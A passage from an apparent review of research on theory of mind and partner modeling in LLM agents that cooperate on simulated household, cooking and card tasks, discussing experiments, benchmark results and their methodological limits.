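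This agent estimates which of a fixed list of skills, such as chopping or washing, its partner is carrying out:

bₜ(ψ) ∝ b₀(ψ) × Π π(aₗ | τₗ, ψ)

Here b₀(ψ) is the earlier probability that the partner is using skill ψ, and each π is the chance that someone using that skill would take the observed action aₗ, given the history τₗ. If washing and chopping start out equally likely, and the partner steps towards the sink with probability 0.8 when washing and 0.2 when chopping, then one such step raises the probability of washing to 80% and a second raises it to 94%. If the partner then does something unlikely for someone who is washing, the agent stops and replans.

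Goel and colleagues tested two uses of this estimate: including it in the planner's prompt and using it to trigger replanning. In an open kitchen with partners who preferred plating and washing, agents averaged 1,080 points without the estimate, 1,190 with it only in the prompt, 1,405 with it only triggering replanning, and 1,533 with both. Scores varied widely, with standard deviations above 400, and in one other setting the agents without the estimate scored highest. Still, averaged over open kitchens, this agent and ProAgent identified the partner's skill about equally often (79% and 78% of the time), but Goel and colleagues' agent failed to act suitably on a correct estimate in 20% of decisions, compared with 41% for ProAgent. Adding a partner record to a prompt may therefore achieve little unless something makes the agent reconsider its plan.

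Modeling a partner's goals can also help when the partner is a person. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), people and a robot needed 5.2 steps on average when the robot explicitly inferred the person's hidden goal, and 6.4 when the same kind of language-model planner worked without that inference. The paper describes this result as consistent with a benefit from the inference, which is suitably cautious given the small difference.

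Modeling a partner can also cause coordination to fail. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) defines an agent's order by how deeply it reasons about its partner's actions. A first-order agent assumes that its partner doesn't reason about others. Suppose Alice and Bob are both first-order agents, and each would fetch the apple if left alone. Each predicts that the other will fetch it and goes for the cup instead, so nobody brings the apple. The paper proposes that an agent adapt to its partner's order. If the agents can talk, one can say "I'll take the apple", which solves the problem with less reasoning.

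These experiments are better evidence than Li and colleagues' that information about a partner can help an agent beyond what it gains from remembering the state of the world. But the information is mostly about what the partner wants or is doing, and the agent can often see what the partner is doing. The experiments therefore don't settle whether Bob would benefit from recording that Alice, two rooms away, still thinks the apple is in the bedroom.

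### Treating messages as uncertain evidence

*Where Do You Mean?* (Jian, November 2026) addresses that situation more directly, with a design for a team of simulated robots that have different views and abilities. An overhead observer can see the target but can't move it. A picker can lift it but may not see it, and a carrier can take a loaded basket to the goal but can't easily tell whether the basket is full. The robots are allowed to exchange only ordinary sentences, such as "the target is left of the red tree", with no coordinates or shared map.

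Each robot keeps private beliefs about where things are, what its teammates are doing and how likely its actions are to work. It also keeps a separate model of what each teammate may know and intend. This model stops at first-order partner beliefs, as CoBel-World's does. Unlike CoBel-World, it uses probabilities, and it discounts messages that may be unreliable:

b₊(x) ∝ b(x) [κL(x) + (1 − κ)U(x)]^α

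Here b(x) is the receiver's current belief that the object is at x, L(x) is how well the message fits that location, and κ is the sender's reliability. U(x) represents an uninformative message, and α reduces the effect of evidence the receiver has already partly heard.

Suppose Alice thinks the apple is equally likely to be in the bedroom or the living room, and Bob reports seeing it in the bedroom. The report's fit is 0.9 for the bedroom and 0.1 for the living room, and U is 0.5 for both. If Bob's reliability is 0.8, Alice's belief in the bedroom rises to 82%, compared with 90% if she trusted him fully. If she keeps his reliability at 0.8 but sets α to 0.5 because the report partly repeats something she has heard, her belief rises only to 68%. The humanoid accepted a false report that the imaginary kettle had already been moved, and an agent that updated its beliefs this way would be less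 likely to make that mistake.

The sender's model of its partner determines what is worth reporting. Evidence e is useful to receiver j to the extent that it leads to a better decision:

Δⱼ(e | bʲ) = maxₐ Q(τ(bʲ, e), a) − maxₐ Q(bʲ, a)

bʲ is the receiver's belief, τ(bʲ, e) is that belief after hearing e, and Q is the team's expected reward from an action a. A robot compares speaking, asking, acting and staying silent by their expected reward after costs. This generalizes the calculation in which Bob should announce the apple only if Alice probably doesn't know where it is. It also allows for differences between teammates, since a landmark that helps the picker find the target may be useless to the carrier.

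Jian has no results yet that test this idea. The simulator has completed two scripted deliveries, which shows that the robots' basic movements work, but the full team of skills and the belief system are still to come. The evaluation plan is still valuable because it includes a version that lacks only the model of what the receiver knows.

### Learning rules instead of tracking beliefs

LLawCo, from June 2026, offers a rival remedy for bad coordination, because its agents rely on learned rules instead of a record of what their partner believes. Zhou and colleagues compared it with other methods on PARTNR-Dialog. The table gives success rates:

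| Model | Silent agents | RoCo | CoELA | Talking as an action | LLawCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 52% | 51% | 49% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73% | 66% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59% | 56% | 42% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 64% | 69% | 62% | 70% | 74% |

In this table, RoCo is a simple version in which agents talk for three rounds at the start and then work in silence. LLawCo did better than every other talking method. Its reported average gain of 4.5 points uses the "talking as an action" column as the baseline throughout. Against the best other talking method for each model, the average gain is 3.8 points.

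LLawCo's agents also sent 55% to 82% fewer messages than CoELA's, about one to two per episode compared with four to seven. CoBel-World cut token use by a similar proportion, though the tasks and measures differ. LLawCo's result shows that agents can talk much less and still do better without explicit models of each other's beliefs.

The rules affect behaviour. In one test, Zhou and colleagues asked an agent the same type of question 100 times. It chose to send a message 55 times without any rules and 92 times with them, but only 19 times when "Prioritize Immediate Action" replaced "Begin with a Plan".

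Much of the gain may come from doing the household tasks better. With Gemma, the agents justified 48% of the actions in their training data by a rule about doing things in the right order, 30% by a rule about getting close enough to objects, and under 10% by a rule about avoiding conflicts over objects. With Qwen, success fell from 74% to 69% without fine-tuning and to 67% without the learned rules. Handwritten rules worked almost as well as the learned ones, at 73%.

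LLawCo and CoBel-World both improve teamwork, but they also change how well each agent works on its own. Nobody has compared them using the same language model and tasks, so we can't tell from their scores whether rules or beliefs work better.

### An ablation that would separate memory from a partner model

*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) studies language models playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. It examines whether a graph of players' beliefs helps the models by giving them information they lack or by doing reasoning they can't do. The paper finds that in full games the graph helps mainly by extracting the current state of play. So even a record of other players' beliefs may help mostly as an organized memory.

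The most informative ablation of CoBel-World would delete only the entries of the form nᵢ BEL (nⱼ BEL s), which record what an agent thinks its partner believes. The agents would keep their world beliefs, their messages, their partner's visible state and their own planning. They would still predict the partner's plans and decide at each point whether to speak. Both versions should use the same language model and the same number of calls to it, with the full history in the prompt so that neither has an advantage in memory.

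Two more versions would help to interpret the result. In one, the agents would keep the full history but have no written beliefs, to show how much the world record adds. In the other, the partner record would contain entries from a different episode. If these wrong entries did not change the result, the agents would not be using the partner record, even when it was accurate.

The tasks would also need objects that move while one agent is away. If Bob carries the apple out of the bedroom while Alice is in the kitchen, a complete memory contains where the apple is, where Alice was and what he last told her. The ablation would show whether he also needs a written entry for her false belief in order to correct it.

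## Seeing the partner, sharing knowledge and predicting its actions compared

Most systems give an agent several kinds of knowledge about its partner at once. In October 2026, Szlatincsán and colleagues separated three of them, using pairs of PARTNR agents that sent each other no messages. The agents could see what their partner was doing, pool what they knew about objects, or follow an instruction to predict the partner's next action. The first two mostly helped, but the instruction to predict almost always lowered success.

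### Two agents slower than one

The experiment follows up on a problem that Chang and colleagues found when they introduced PARTNR in 2024. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on tasks in which the agents had to search for the objects. One agent working alone needed 2,519 steps on average. Two agents needed 2,298 under a central planner, but 3,295 when each planned for itself. All three arrangements succeeded on 73% or 74% of tasks, so adding a second agent with its own planner slowed the work without much changing the success rate. Wasted effort, the share of successful actions that did not advance the task, was also 300% higher than for a single agent. The agents moved objects the task did not require or repeated what their partner had already done.

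People did better in tests with 129 participants, where one person needed 3,047 steps and two people needed 2,370. Pairs wasted more effort than people working alone (15% against 9%) but still finished sooner, so a team can work well despite some duplication. A person working with a robot run by the same Llama model took 4,268 steps, far more than a person alone. With a smaller fine-tuned model that responded 8.6 times faster, the figure fell to 3,443, so slow responses probably explain part of the delay.

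Chang and colleagues concluded that agents would work faster if they knew or could infer their partner's intentions. But the central planner in their comparison knew both agents' states and chose both their actions, so it had no intentions to infer. The comparison cannot show which of these advantages saved the thousand steps.

### Three kinds of partner information

Szlatincsán and colleagues let each agent plan for itself and build its map only from what it saw. They then switched three additions on or off:

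- Seeing the partner: while Alice and Bob are in the same room, Bob's prompt describes what Alice is doing, for example picking up an apple. When she is elsewhere, he learns only that she is acting in another room.
- Pooling knowledge: whenever the two are in the same room, software updates both maps with everything either agent knows about the objects. The maps don't show which agent an entry came from.
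- Predicting: before choosing its own action, each agent has to name its partner's next one.

With prediction on, the first line of the planning cycle becomes

(Rₖ, âₖ, aₖ) ~ LLM(Hₖ₋₁ ⊕ oₖ)

where âₖ is the action the agent expects from its partner. The reasoning, the prediction and the chosen action all go into the prompt history.

The three switches give eight combinations. The researchers tested four models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026, and ran each model once on 1,000 tasks under each combination. The success rate from one run has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points in a single comparison is weak evidence of a real difference.

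These are the results without prediction. Each cell gives wasted effort, here the share of actions that were unnecessary rearrangements, followed by the number of steps:

| Model | Neither | Seeing the partner | Pooling knowledge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.3%; 4,214 | 58.5%; 4,022 | 69.6%; 4,914 | 58.5%; 3,781 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.4%; 3,056 | 36.5%; 3,425 | 43.0%; 3,041 | 36.5%; 3,095 |
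| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3%; 4,118 | 33.0%; 3,193 | 38.2%; 3,081 | 33.3%; 2,911 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2%; 3,857 | 28.1%; 3,112 | 34.8%; 2,951 | 27.5%; 2,794 |

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for every model, by about ten points for DeepSeek and eleven for Gemini. Sharing knowledge shortened Gemini's episodes by 25% and DeepSeek's by 23%. Neither changed the success rate much, except that sharing knowledge lowered it for the smallest model.

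Seeing the partner shortened Gemini's episodes by 22% and DeepSeek's by 19%, but made Llama-3.1-70B's 12% longer. Its effect on time makes the division less clear than Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest when they conclude that seeing the partner mainly improves the quality of the work, while pooling mainly saves time. For Gemini and DeepSeek, having both additions was only slightly better than having one. This makes sense, because Bob can often learn the same thing either by watching Alice pick up the apple or by noticing that its place on his map has changed.

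The agents' division of labour hardly changed, with the robot completing 52% to 61% of the subtasks in all 32 runs. The robot usually finished first and left the simulated human to work alone. This is probably because only the human can clean, fill or switch on objects, and these jobs tend to come after someone has moved the objects into place. The added information mainly shortened the time the human worked alone, which helps explain why it saved time without raising success.

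### Knowing everything about the house

In the "seeing" condition, when the agents share a room, each agent's map also gains whatever its partner can see at that moment, so part of the benefit may come from shared perception. In a control experiment, Szlatincsán and colleagues made shared perception redundant by giving both Llama models the true location of every object at all times. Seeing the partner still reduced wasted effort, from 60.0% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 35.6% to 31.5% for the larger one, so information about the partner's activity is useful in itself.

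The control also tests the argument that perfect communication makes partner models unnecessary. Both agents had the same complete and correct facts about the objects, which is more than messages could give them. Their episodes were 43% shorter because they no longer had to search. But the larger model's success rate stayed at about 77%, and its wasted effort fell only from 39.4% to 35.6%.

Szlatincsán and colleagues attribute the remaining wasted effort to both agents choosing the same object, but some of it probably has other causes, since a lone agent also moves the wrong objects. In the 2024 experiment, two separate planners wasted about four times as much effort as a single agent. If the same ratio held here, about a quarter of the waste would remain even without a partner.

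### Shared facts without a source

Pooling knowledge made Llama-3.1-8B worse. Its success rate fell from 60.9% to 54.3%, its episodes became 17% longer, and it wasted nearly 70% of its actions. The software copied everything instantly and without errors, so lost or garbled information cannot be the cause.

Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that the model could not connect changes on its map with its partner's activity. Suppose Bob's map suddenly shows an apple on the kitchen counter. If he does not realise that Alice has just put it there for a reason, he may treat it as one more object to move. Consistent with this explanation, the model's success rate recovered to 62.3% when it could also see its partner. Predicting the partner's actions also seemed to help in this one condition, cutting wasted effort from 69.6% to 62.7% and raising success by 1.9 points, though that small a gain in success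 could be chance.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and one result fits it badly. In the control with complete knowledge, the map also changed without showing who had caused the change, yet the same model had its highest success rate in the study, 64.7%. A direct test would label each shared entry with its source, for example "apple on the counter, from Alice". Szlatincsán and colleagues recommend such labels as an easy addition to real systems. The label would show where a fact came from, but not whether Alice still believes it.

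### Telling agents to predict

The table shows success rates without and with the instruction to predict:

| Model | Neither | Seeing the partner | Pooling knowledge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% → 55.0% | 58.8% → 56.6% | 54.3% → 56.2% | 62.3% → 57.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% → 72.9% | 76.2% → 72.5% | 76.9% → 72.1% | 77.5% → 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4% → 76.0% | 81.2% → 79.1% | 79.9% → 75.8% | 81.1% → 78.6% |
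| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3% → 75.2% | 83.6% → 78.4% | 82.2% → 75.6% | 82.4% → 80.0% |

Success fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by between 2.1 and 7.1 points. If the instruction made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 trials. That figure assumes the comparisons are independent, but they are not fully independent because the same models and tasks recur. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern, even with one run per condition. Success also fell in all four comparisons where the agents had complete knowledge of the objects, so the harm does not depend on the agents lacking information about the house.

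Agents told to predict their partner's actions did think about the partner more. They mentioned it in 55% to 100% of their replanning steps, compared with 10% to 53% without the instruction. Without it, the models that mentioned their partner more often also succeeded more often, but four models are too few to show that one caused the other. When the instruction requires such mentions, counting them does not show how well the agents coordinate.

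The instruction also added the partner's possible actions to the prompt and one prediction to the history at each replanning. The model had to fit its thoughts about both agents into the same 250-token limit, which may have left less room for planning its own action. The longer prompt alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because seeing the partner also lengthened the prompt without doing comparable harm.

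### Recognizing an action and anticipating the next one

Szlatincsán and colleagues scored the predictions in two ways. When Bob makes a prediction, Alice is usually in the middle of an action. Suppose she is carrying a cup to a table and will then put it down. The lenient score accepts either her current action, walking to the table, or her next one, placing the cup. The strict score accepts only the next one:

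T_lenient = {a_current, a_next}

T_strict = {a_next}

If Bob can see Alice walking, he can earn the lenient point by naming what she is already doing.

On the lenient score, the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, named the right type of action about 56% of the time when it had both kinds of partner information. On the strict score, no model exceeded 35.4% in the main experiment, or 45.9% even when the agents knew the location of every object. Predictions with the right type of action also had the right object, place and other details only about half the time.

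Seeing the partner helped with recognition more than with anticipation. In the control with complete knowledge, it raised the larger Llama model's lenient scores by 7 to 9 points but not its strict scores.

These scores are evidence against the idea that copies of one model can predict each other by asking "what would I do?" Both agents ran the same model, set to pick its most likely output, and in the control they also knew the same facts about the objects. Their different roles, actions and histories were apparently enough to make them hard to predict. Models that were better at the tasks were also not always better at prediction. DeepSeek had the highest success rates, but with neither kind of partner information, its robot predicted the human's actions less accurately than Llama-3.1-8B's did.

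### Why prediction might lower success

Szlatincsán and colleagues propose that agents commit too early. For example, Bob predicts that Alice will fetch the apple, treats that as done, and goes to find a cup. If Alice is on her way to wash a plate instead, nobody brings the apple.

Two results support this. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, as one would expect if agents were leaving jobs to each other instead of duplicating them. And as DeepSeek's robot became better at predicting, the instruction did less harm:

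| Partner information | Correct action types, lenient score | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27.9% | 7.1 points |
| Pooling knowledge | 37.1% | 6.6 points |
| Seeing the partner | 43.8% | 5.2 points |
| Both | 49.0% | 2.4 points |

But Gemini followed this pattern only loosely, and the Llama models did not follow it at all. The extra failures also don't always look like one forgotten part of the task. With neither kind of partner information, the instruction lowered DeepSeek's success rate by 7.1 points and its percentage of completed work by 3.9, so each extra failure left roughly half the task undone. A typical task has four or five parts, so forgetting one would leave only a fifth to a quarter undone. For Gemini the losses were 4.4 and 1.2 points, or about a quarter of the task per extra failure, which fits one forgotten part better. To test the explanation properly, researchers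 would have to change the predictions, for example by giving some agents correct ones and others wrong ones.

Another possible cause is that both agents were told to predict each other's actions. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* includes a game in which two agents score only if they choose different options. Pairs scored nothing when both agents predicted their partner's choice and assumed the partner was not doing the same, but they earned the maximum of 75 points when only one agent predicted. In a cooking task with a limit of 100 steps, pairs took 96 steps on average when both agents predicted in this way and about 44 when only one did. Household agents should mirror each other less exactly, because they have different abilities and replan at different moments. Still, Szlatincsán and colleagues gave the instruction to both agents or to neither, and a trial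 with one predicting agent would show whether this matters.

Prediction has helped in other systems. CoBel-World's agents predict each other's plans and did better than its baselines, but they can also send a message when the plans seem to clash. In the cooking game Overcooked, *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports scores of 182.3 with partner prediction and 168.0 without it in one kitchen, and 117.8 and 106.0 in another. The differences are smaller than the variation between games, but the score is higher with prediction in every kitchen listed. The paper suggests that prediction is a less reliable basis for action when the partner is hard to interpret. That could explain the contrast with PARTNR, where an average house has 12 rooms and an action might involve any of 56 pieces of furniture.

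### A person as the partner

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, varied partner modelling and messages in the same experiment. In a version of Overcooked, a person and an agent run by GPT-4o mini made burgers together in a ring-shaped kitchen. Each of the 68 people included in the analysis played three games with an agent that had a theory-of-mind module and three with an agent that lacked it. Every 75 steps, the module wrote a short summary of the person's habits and priorities, which the agent then used to plan. The researchers also divided the participants into four groups according to who could send messages. The table gives the average of each person's best score:

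| Who could send messages | Agent without the module | Agent with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no significant difference to the scores, but participants felt that the agent with the module understood them better, by about a third of a standard deviation. Nobody had told them which agent had it.

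Teams scored lowest when both partners could send messages and highest when neither could. This ranking is uncertain because each group had only 16 to 18 people and scores varied widely. Participants said that sending messages added to their workload, but most of those who could send them averaged fewer than one per game, so sending them can't have taken much time. Participants paid more attention to the agent's actions than to its messages.

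Both players could see the whole kitchen and everything their partner did. The module could infer habits and intentions, but no objects were hidden, so neither player had anything unseen to report or hold a false belief about. The experiment therefore shows that people and agents can coordinate by watching each other, but it didn't test how well they would coordinate in separate rooms.

When the partner was a simple program with fixed rules, the agent scored 136 with the module and 115.5 without it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but with ten games each and standard deviations of 26 and 30, the gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, the module may have made less difference with people because they adapted to either agent. Chang and colleagues saw similar adaptation in PARTNR, where teams of one person and one robot succeeded on 91% or 92% of tasks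 because the people worked around the robot's mistakes.

### When the benefit depends on the model

In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (March 2026), Kostka and Chudziak let three agents send messages and varied what each agent wrote down for itself. The agents delivered food, medicine and security to the districts of a city, whose health declined when supplies ran low. Each agent posted its observations and plans to a shared memory. In some versions, it also wrote private notes on what it expected the others to do. In others, it wrote down its beliefs about the city, and a logic program checked them for contradictions. If the program found any, it explained them, and the agent could revise its beliefs, with up to three attempts in all.

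Kostka and Chudziak conclude that the benefit of such notes depends on the language model. GPT-4o did well in every version, which left little room for improvement. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved with both kinds of notes. Llama-3.1-8B did best when it wrote only about the other agents, and worse when it also had to write its beliefs about the city.

The evidence for this is limited. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers did no formal significance tests. They also give conflicting accounts of which models benefit. They write in their analysis that weaker models often mispredicted the other agents and coordinated worse as a result, but conclude that weaker models were the ones that benefited.

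PARTNR doesn't show a simple relation between model strength and the effect of prediction either. When the agents had complete knowledge of the objects, prediction lowered the larger Llama model's success rate by 0.6 to 1.6 points and the smaller one's by 2.3 to 6.2, which suggests that the instruction to predict harms stronger models less. But in the main experiment, DeepSeek had the highest success rate and also the largest single drop.

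### Actions, beliefs and what to say

These experiments support giving an agent a record of what its partner is visibly doing, which software can supply without working out what the partner believes. They also count against the simple fix of adding a question to the prompt when an agent neglects its partner. When Szlatincsán and colleagues added a question about the partner's next action, success fell.

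These experiments did not test a model of the partner's beliefs. The agents never had to work out what the partner knew, and an agent can be right about its partner's beliefs but still predict its actions badly. The agents also could not send messages, so they could not use knowledge of a partner's beliefs to decide what to tell it, which is the most obvious use of that knowledge. Letting agents send messages might not help, since messages lowered success in some PARTNR experiments.

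Pooling knowledge suggests a way to track a partner's beliefs with little computation. If the agents' maps match whenever they are in the same room, Bob can work out much of what Alice believes about the objects from when they last met and what he has changed since. Ordinary code could keep this record and flag each object he has moved as something to mention, without using a language model to predict anything. Testing this would require agents that can both pool knowledge and send messages, with the record available to half of the teams.

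## Whether agents act on what their partners know

A record of what Alice knows helps Bob only if his language model acts on it. Language models have often failed at the simpler task of using a correct belief about a person to answer a second question about that person. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

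The latest version of the paper covers 21 models, including these:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, which means it faulted people in about 85% of the stories for ignoring something they could not have known. The awareness scores are less impressive than they look because the main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%.

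Gu and colleagues then put the model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt before asking about behaviour and judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement, and GPT-4o's rose to 82.8% and 42.2%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step helped less with behaviour (62.8%) and about as much with judgement (39.2%). In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length that the neighbour should keep away and call animal control, without considering whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

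The reminder is an explicit belief record of a single line, stating what one person knows. The gains are good evidence that a model can use such a line when it answers a question. In the PARTNR experiments, by contrast, telling agents to predict their partner's next action lowered success. A statement of what someone knows may be more useful than a guess at what they will do, but choosing between two answers is also much easier than carrying out a household task.

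The size of the gap depends on the test. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same stories. It scored 99.4% for awareness and 28.9% for behaviour, compared with the 88.1% and 38.5% that Gu and colleagues had reported. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. On two other sets of stories, the three small models Saxena and colleagues tested showed smaller gaps, and sometimes applied mental states better than they identified them.

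### Household tasks with private facts

Juneja, Lu and colleagues released the benchmark *EnactToM* in May 2026 to test the question in a simulated house. It has 300 tasks, mostly for three agents. Every task bars agents from certain rooms and limits how many messages they can send. In 57% of tasks, an agent can message only some of its teammates. A few tasks add devices with hidden effects, such as a switch that controls something in another room.

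All the agents read the same general description of the task, such as preparing the house for an inspection. Each also receives private facts, which Juneja and colleagues call secrets. A secret might name the cabinet where an object belongs or a room the agent cannot enter. Secrets never include instructions on whom to tell or when. In half the tasks, agents also have private side goals. Juneja and colleagues say these do not directly conflict with the shared goal, but in some of their examples the team must leave a fridge open while one agent privately wants it closed.

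The goal of each task is a formula in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. It combines physical conditions with an operator K, where Kᵢ(φ) means that agent i knows φ. An agent knows something if it has seen it or received a message about it. One goal reads, in simplified form:

on(bowl, table) ∧ K₀(K₁(on(bowl, table))) ∧ open(cabinet)

An example goal requires that the bowl is on the table, that agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows the bowl is on the table, and that the cabinet is open. The knowledge condition has a depth of 2, which corresponds to a first-order belief about the partner. The benchmark includes goals with depths from 1 to 3.

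But an episode succeeds if all the physical conditions hold at the end, whether or not the K parts do, so the agents in this example would succeed even if agent 0 never heard about the bowl. Juneja and colleagues turn the K parts into questions for each agent after the episode, such as what agent 2 would report about whether a certain cabinet is open. They measure literal theory of mind by the answers and functional theory of mind by task success.

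An agent can still fail because it doesn't know which cabinet to open or where to put the bowl. The tasks therefore test whether useful facts reach the agents who need them, but they test much less directly whether agents know what their partners know.

### Checking that a task is solvable

A language model writes the tasks, and each has to pass several checks. Software first converts the K operators into ordinary facts that a standard planner can handle. "Agent 1 knows that the bowl is on the table" becomes a fact that turns true in either of two ways: agent 1 is in a position to see the bowl, or someone who knows spends a message on telling agent 1. The planner then looks for a sequence of actions and messages that reaches the goal. In the example, it finds this plan:

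1. Agent 1 puts the bowl on the table and sees it there.
2. Agent 1 sends agent 0 a message that the bowl is on the table.
3. Agent 1 sends agent 0 a second message that agent 1 knows this.
4. Another agent opens the cabinet.

In English, a single message such as "I've put the bowl on the table" would replace both. The plan shows that messages and observation can spread all the knowledge the goal requires. But the planner has access to everyone's secrets, so it can determine from the start who needs which fact. The agents have to work that out, which is why Juneja and colleagues withhold the planner from them.

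Two language models also score each task on eight criteria, such as whether every agent is necessary and whether the secrets give away a strategy. In the last check, agents attempt the task with all the secrets revealed to everyone. The pipeline rejects the task if they fail, because it may require too much searching or handling of objects. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information.

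The agents under test get twice as many turns and messages as in the revealed-secrets version, or about 19 turns on average. This leaves some room for the extra work of exchanging facts.

### Solving the tasks and answering the questions

Juneja and colleagues ran seven models three times on each task in a standard set and a hard set. The table gives the share of runs in which agents solved the task and the share in which they answered the belief questions correctly:

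| Model | Standard, solved | Standard, answered | Hard, solved | Hard, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
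| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

Some runs of the last three models are missing and count as failures, which may explain DeepSeek's 0%. On the hard set, no model solved any task in all three runs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

Of the 40 failed episodes they read, they classed 37 as failures to track or pass on knowledge. In seven, an agent held back a fact until a partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent acted without making sure that the teammate who needed to know was aware of it. In four, agents wasted scarce messages on the wrong recipient or on unimportant content. The rest include agents that asked a partner to do something it couldn't do, and agents that mishandled their private goals.

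One failure involved three agents, here called Alice, Bob and Carol, and a picture frame that belonged on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Alice knew the right cabinet but could not enter the kitchen. Bob knew that the frame was in a closet he could not enter. Carol knew neither fact. Alice spent the first four turns searching the house and told nobody about the cabinet. On turn 5, Bob guessed that the frame belonged on cabinet 40 and told Carol to fetch it and put it there. Carol did so on turn 10, and on turn 13 Bob told her that all the goals were complete. Alice did not ask Carol to move the frame to cabinet 43 until turn 16, when the episode was nearly over.

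Alice could have prevented this just by realising that the others had not read her private instructions. A rule requiring agents to share such instructions on the first turn would have worked just as well. Bob could also have asked which cabinet was right instead of naming one. Alice clearly failed to pass on what she knew, but the episode doesn't show that she needed a lasting model of what Bob and Carol believed.

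Another example casts doubt on the claim that poor communication caused 37 of the 40 failures. An agent opened a fridge, as the task required, and never told its teammates. Juneja and colleagues count this as a breakdown in the chain of knowledge. But success required only that the fridge be open, so the agent's silence could not by itself have caused the failure. Two turns before the end, the same agent wrote that the team still needed to find a bottle, so the task may have failed because the team had not found it. The audit is good evidence that agents often communicate badly, but weaker evidence that this is why they failed.

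### How much of the gap the benchmark creates

The gap between 6.7% and 63.3% for Gemini-Pro is far too large to be chance, but it is partly due to how Juneja and colleagues built the hard set. The model that writes new tasks gets earlier ones as examples. Tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed made up 80% of these examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set. The pipeline also keeps a task only if a target model fails it with the secrets hidden and solves it with them revealed.

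The belief questions were not selected for difficulty as the tasks were. Suppose a model solves half of all tasks and answers half of all questions correctly, with no connection between the two. If researchers keep only the tasks it usually fails, its task score will be low, but its question score will still be about 50%. The model will seem unable to act on its beliefs, even though the selection caused the whole difference. Gemini, o3 and Kimi also did badly, although they supplied none of the failed examples, so the hard tasks are difficult for other models besides those that shaped them.

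The questions in the hard set also seem to have been easier. The average task score fell by 13 points from the standard set to the hard set, while the average question score rose by 26. About two thirds of the increase in the gap between the two scores therefore came from better answers, which a weakness in acting does not easily explain.

On the standard set, models on average solved tasks and answered questions correctly at almost the same rate. Gemini-Pro solved tasks more often than it answered questions correctly (39.2% against 27.5%), and Gemini-Flash did so by a wider margin. Only o3 and GPT-5.4-mini did clearly better on the questions than on the tasks. The standard set therefore doesn't support the claim that acting on a belief is always harder than reporting it.

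Both sets of results also seem to rest on fewer tasks than the 150 per set that Juneja and colleagues describe. Gemini-Pro solved 62.5% of the standard tasks at least once, which would be 93.75 tasks out of 150 but exactly 25 out of 40. The other overall percentages and the error margins also fit 40 tasks, 22 of them fully cooperative and 18 with private side goals. Gemini-Pro shows the same pattern on the cooperative tasks alone: it solved 53.0% and answered 34.8% on the standard set, and solved 7.6% and answered 60.6% on the hard set.

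No model solved a hard task three times in a row, but with so few tasks, this adds little information beyond the average success rates. Gemini-Pro succeeded in 8 of its 120 runs on the hard set, each time on a different task. If it had a 6.7% chance of success in every run, it would solve a given task three times in a row in about one of every 3,400 sets of three runs.

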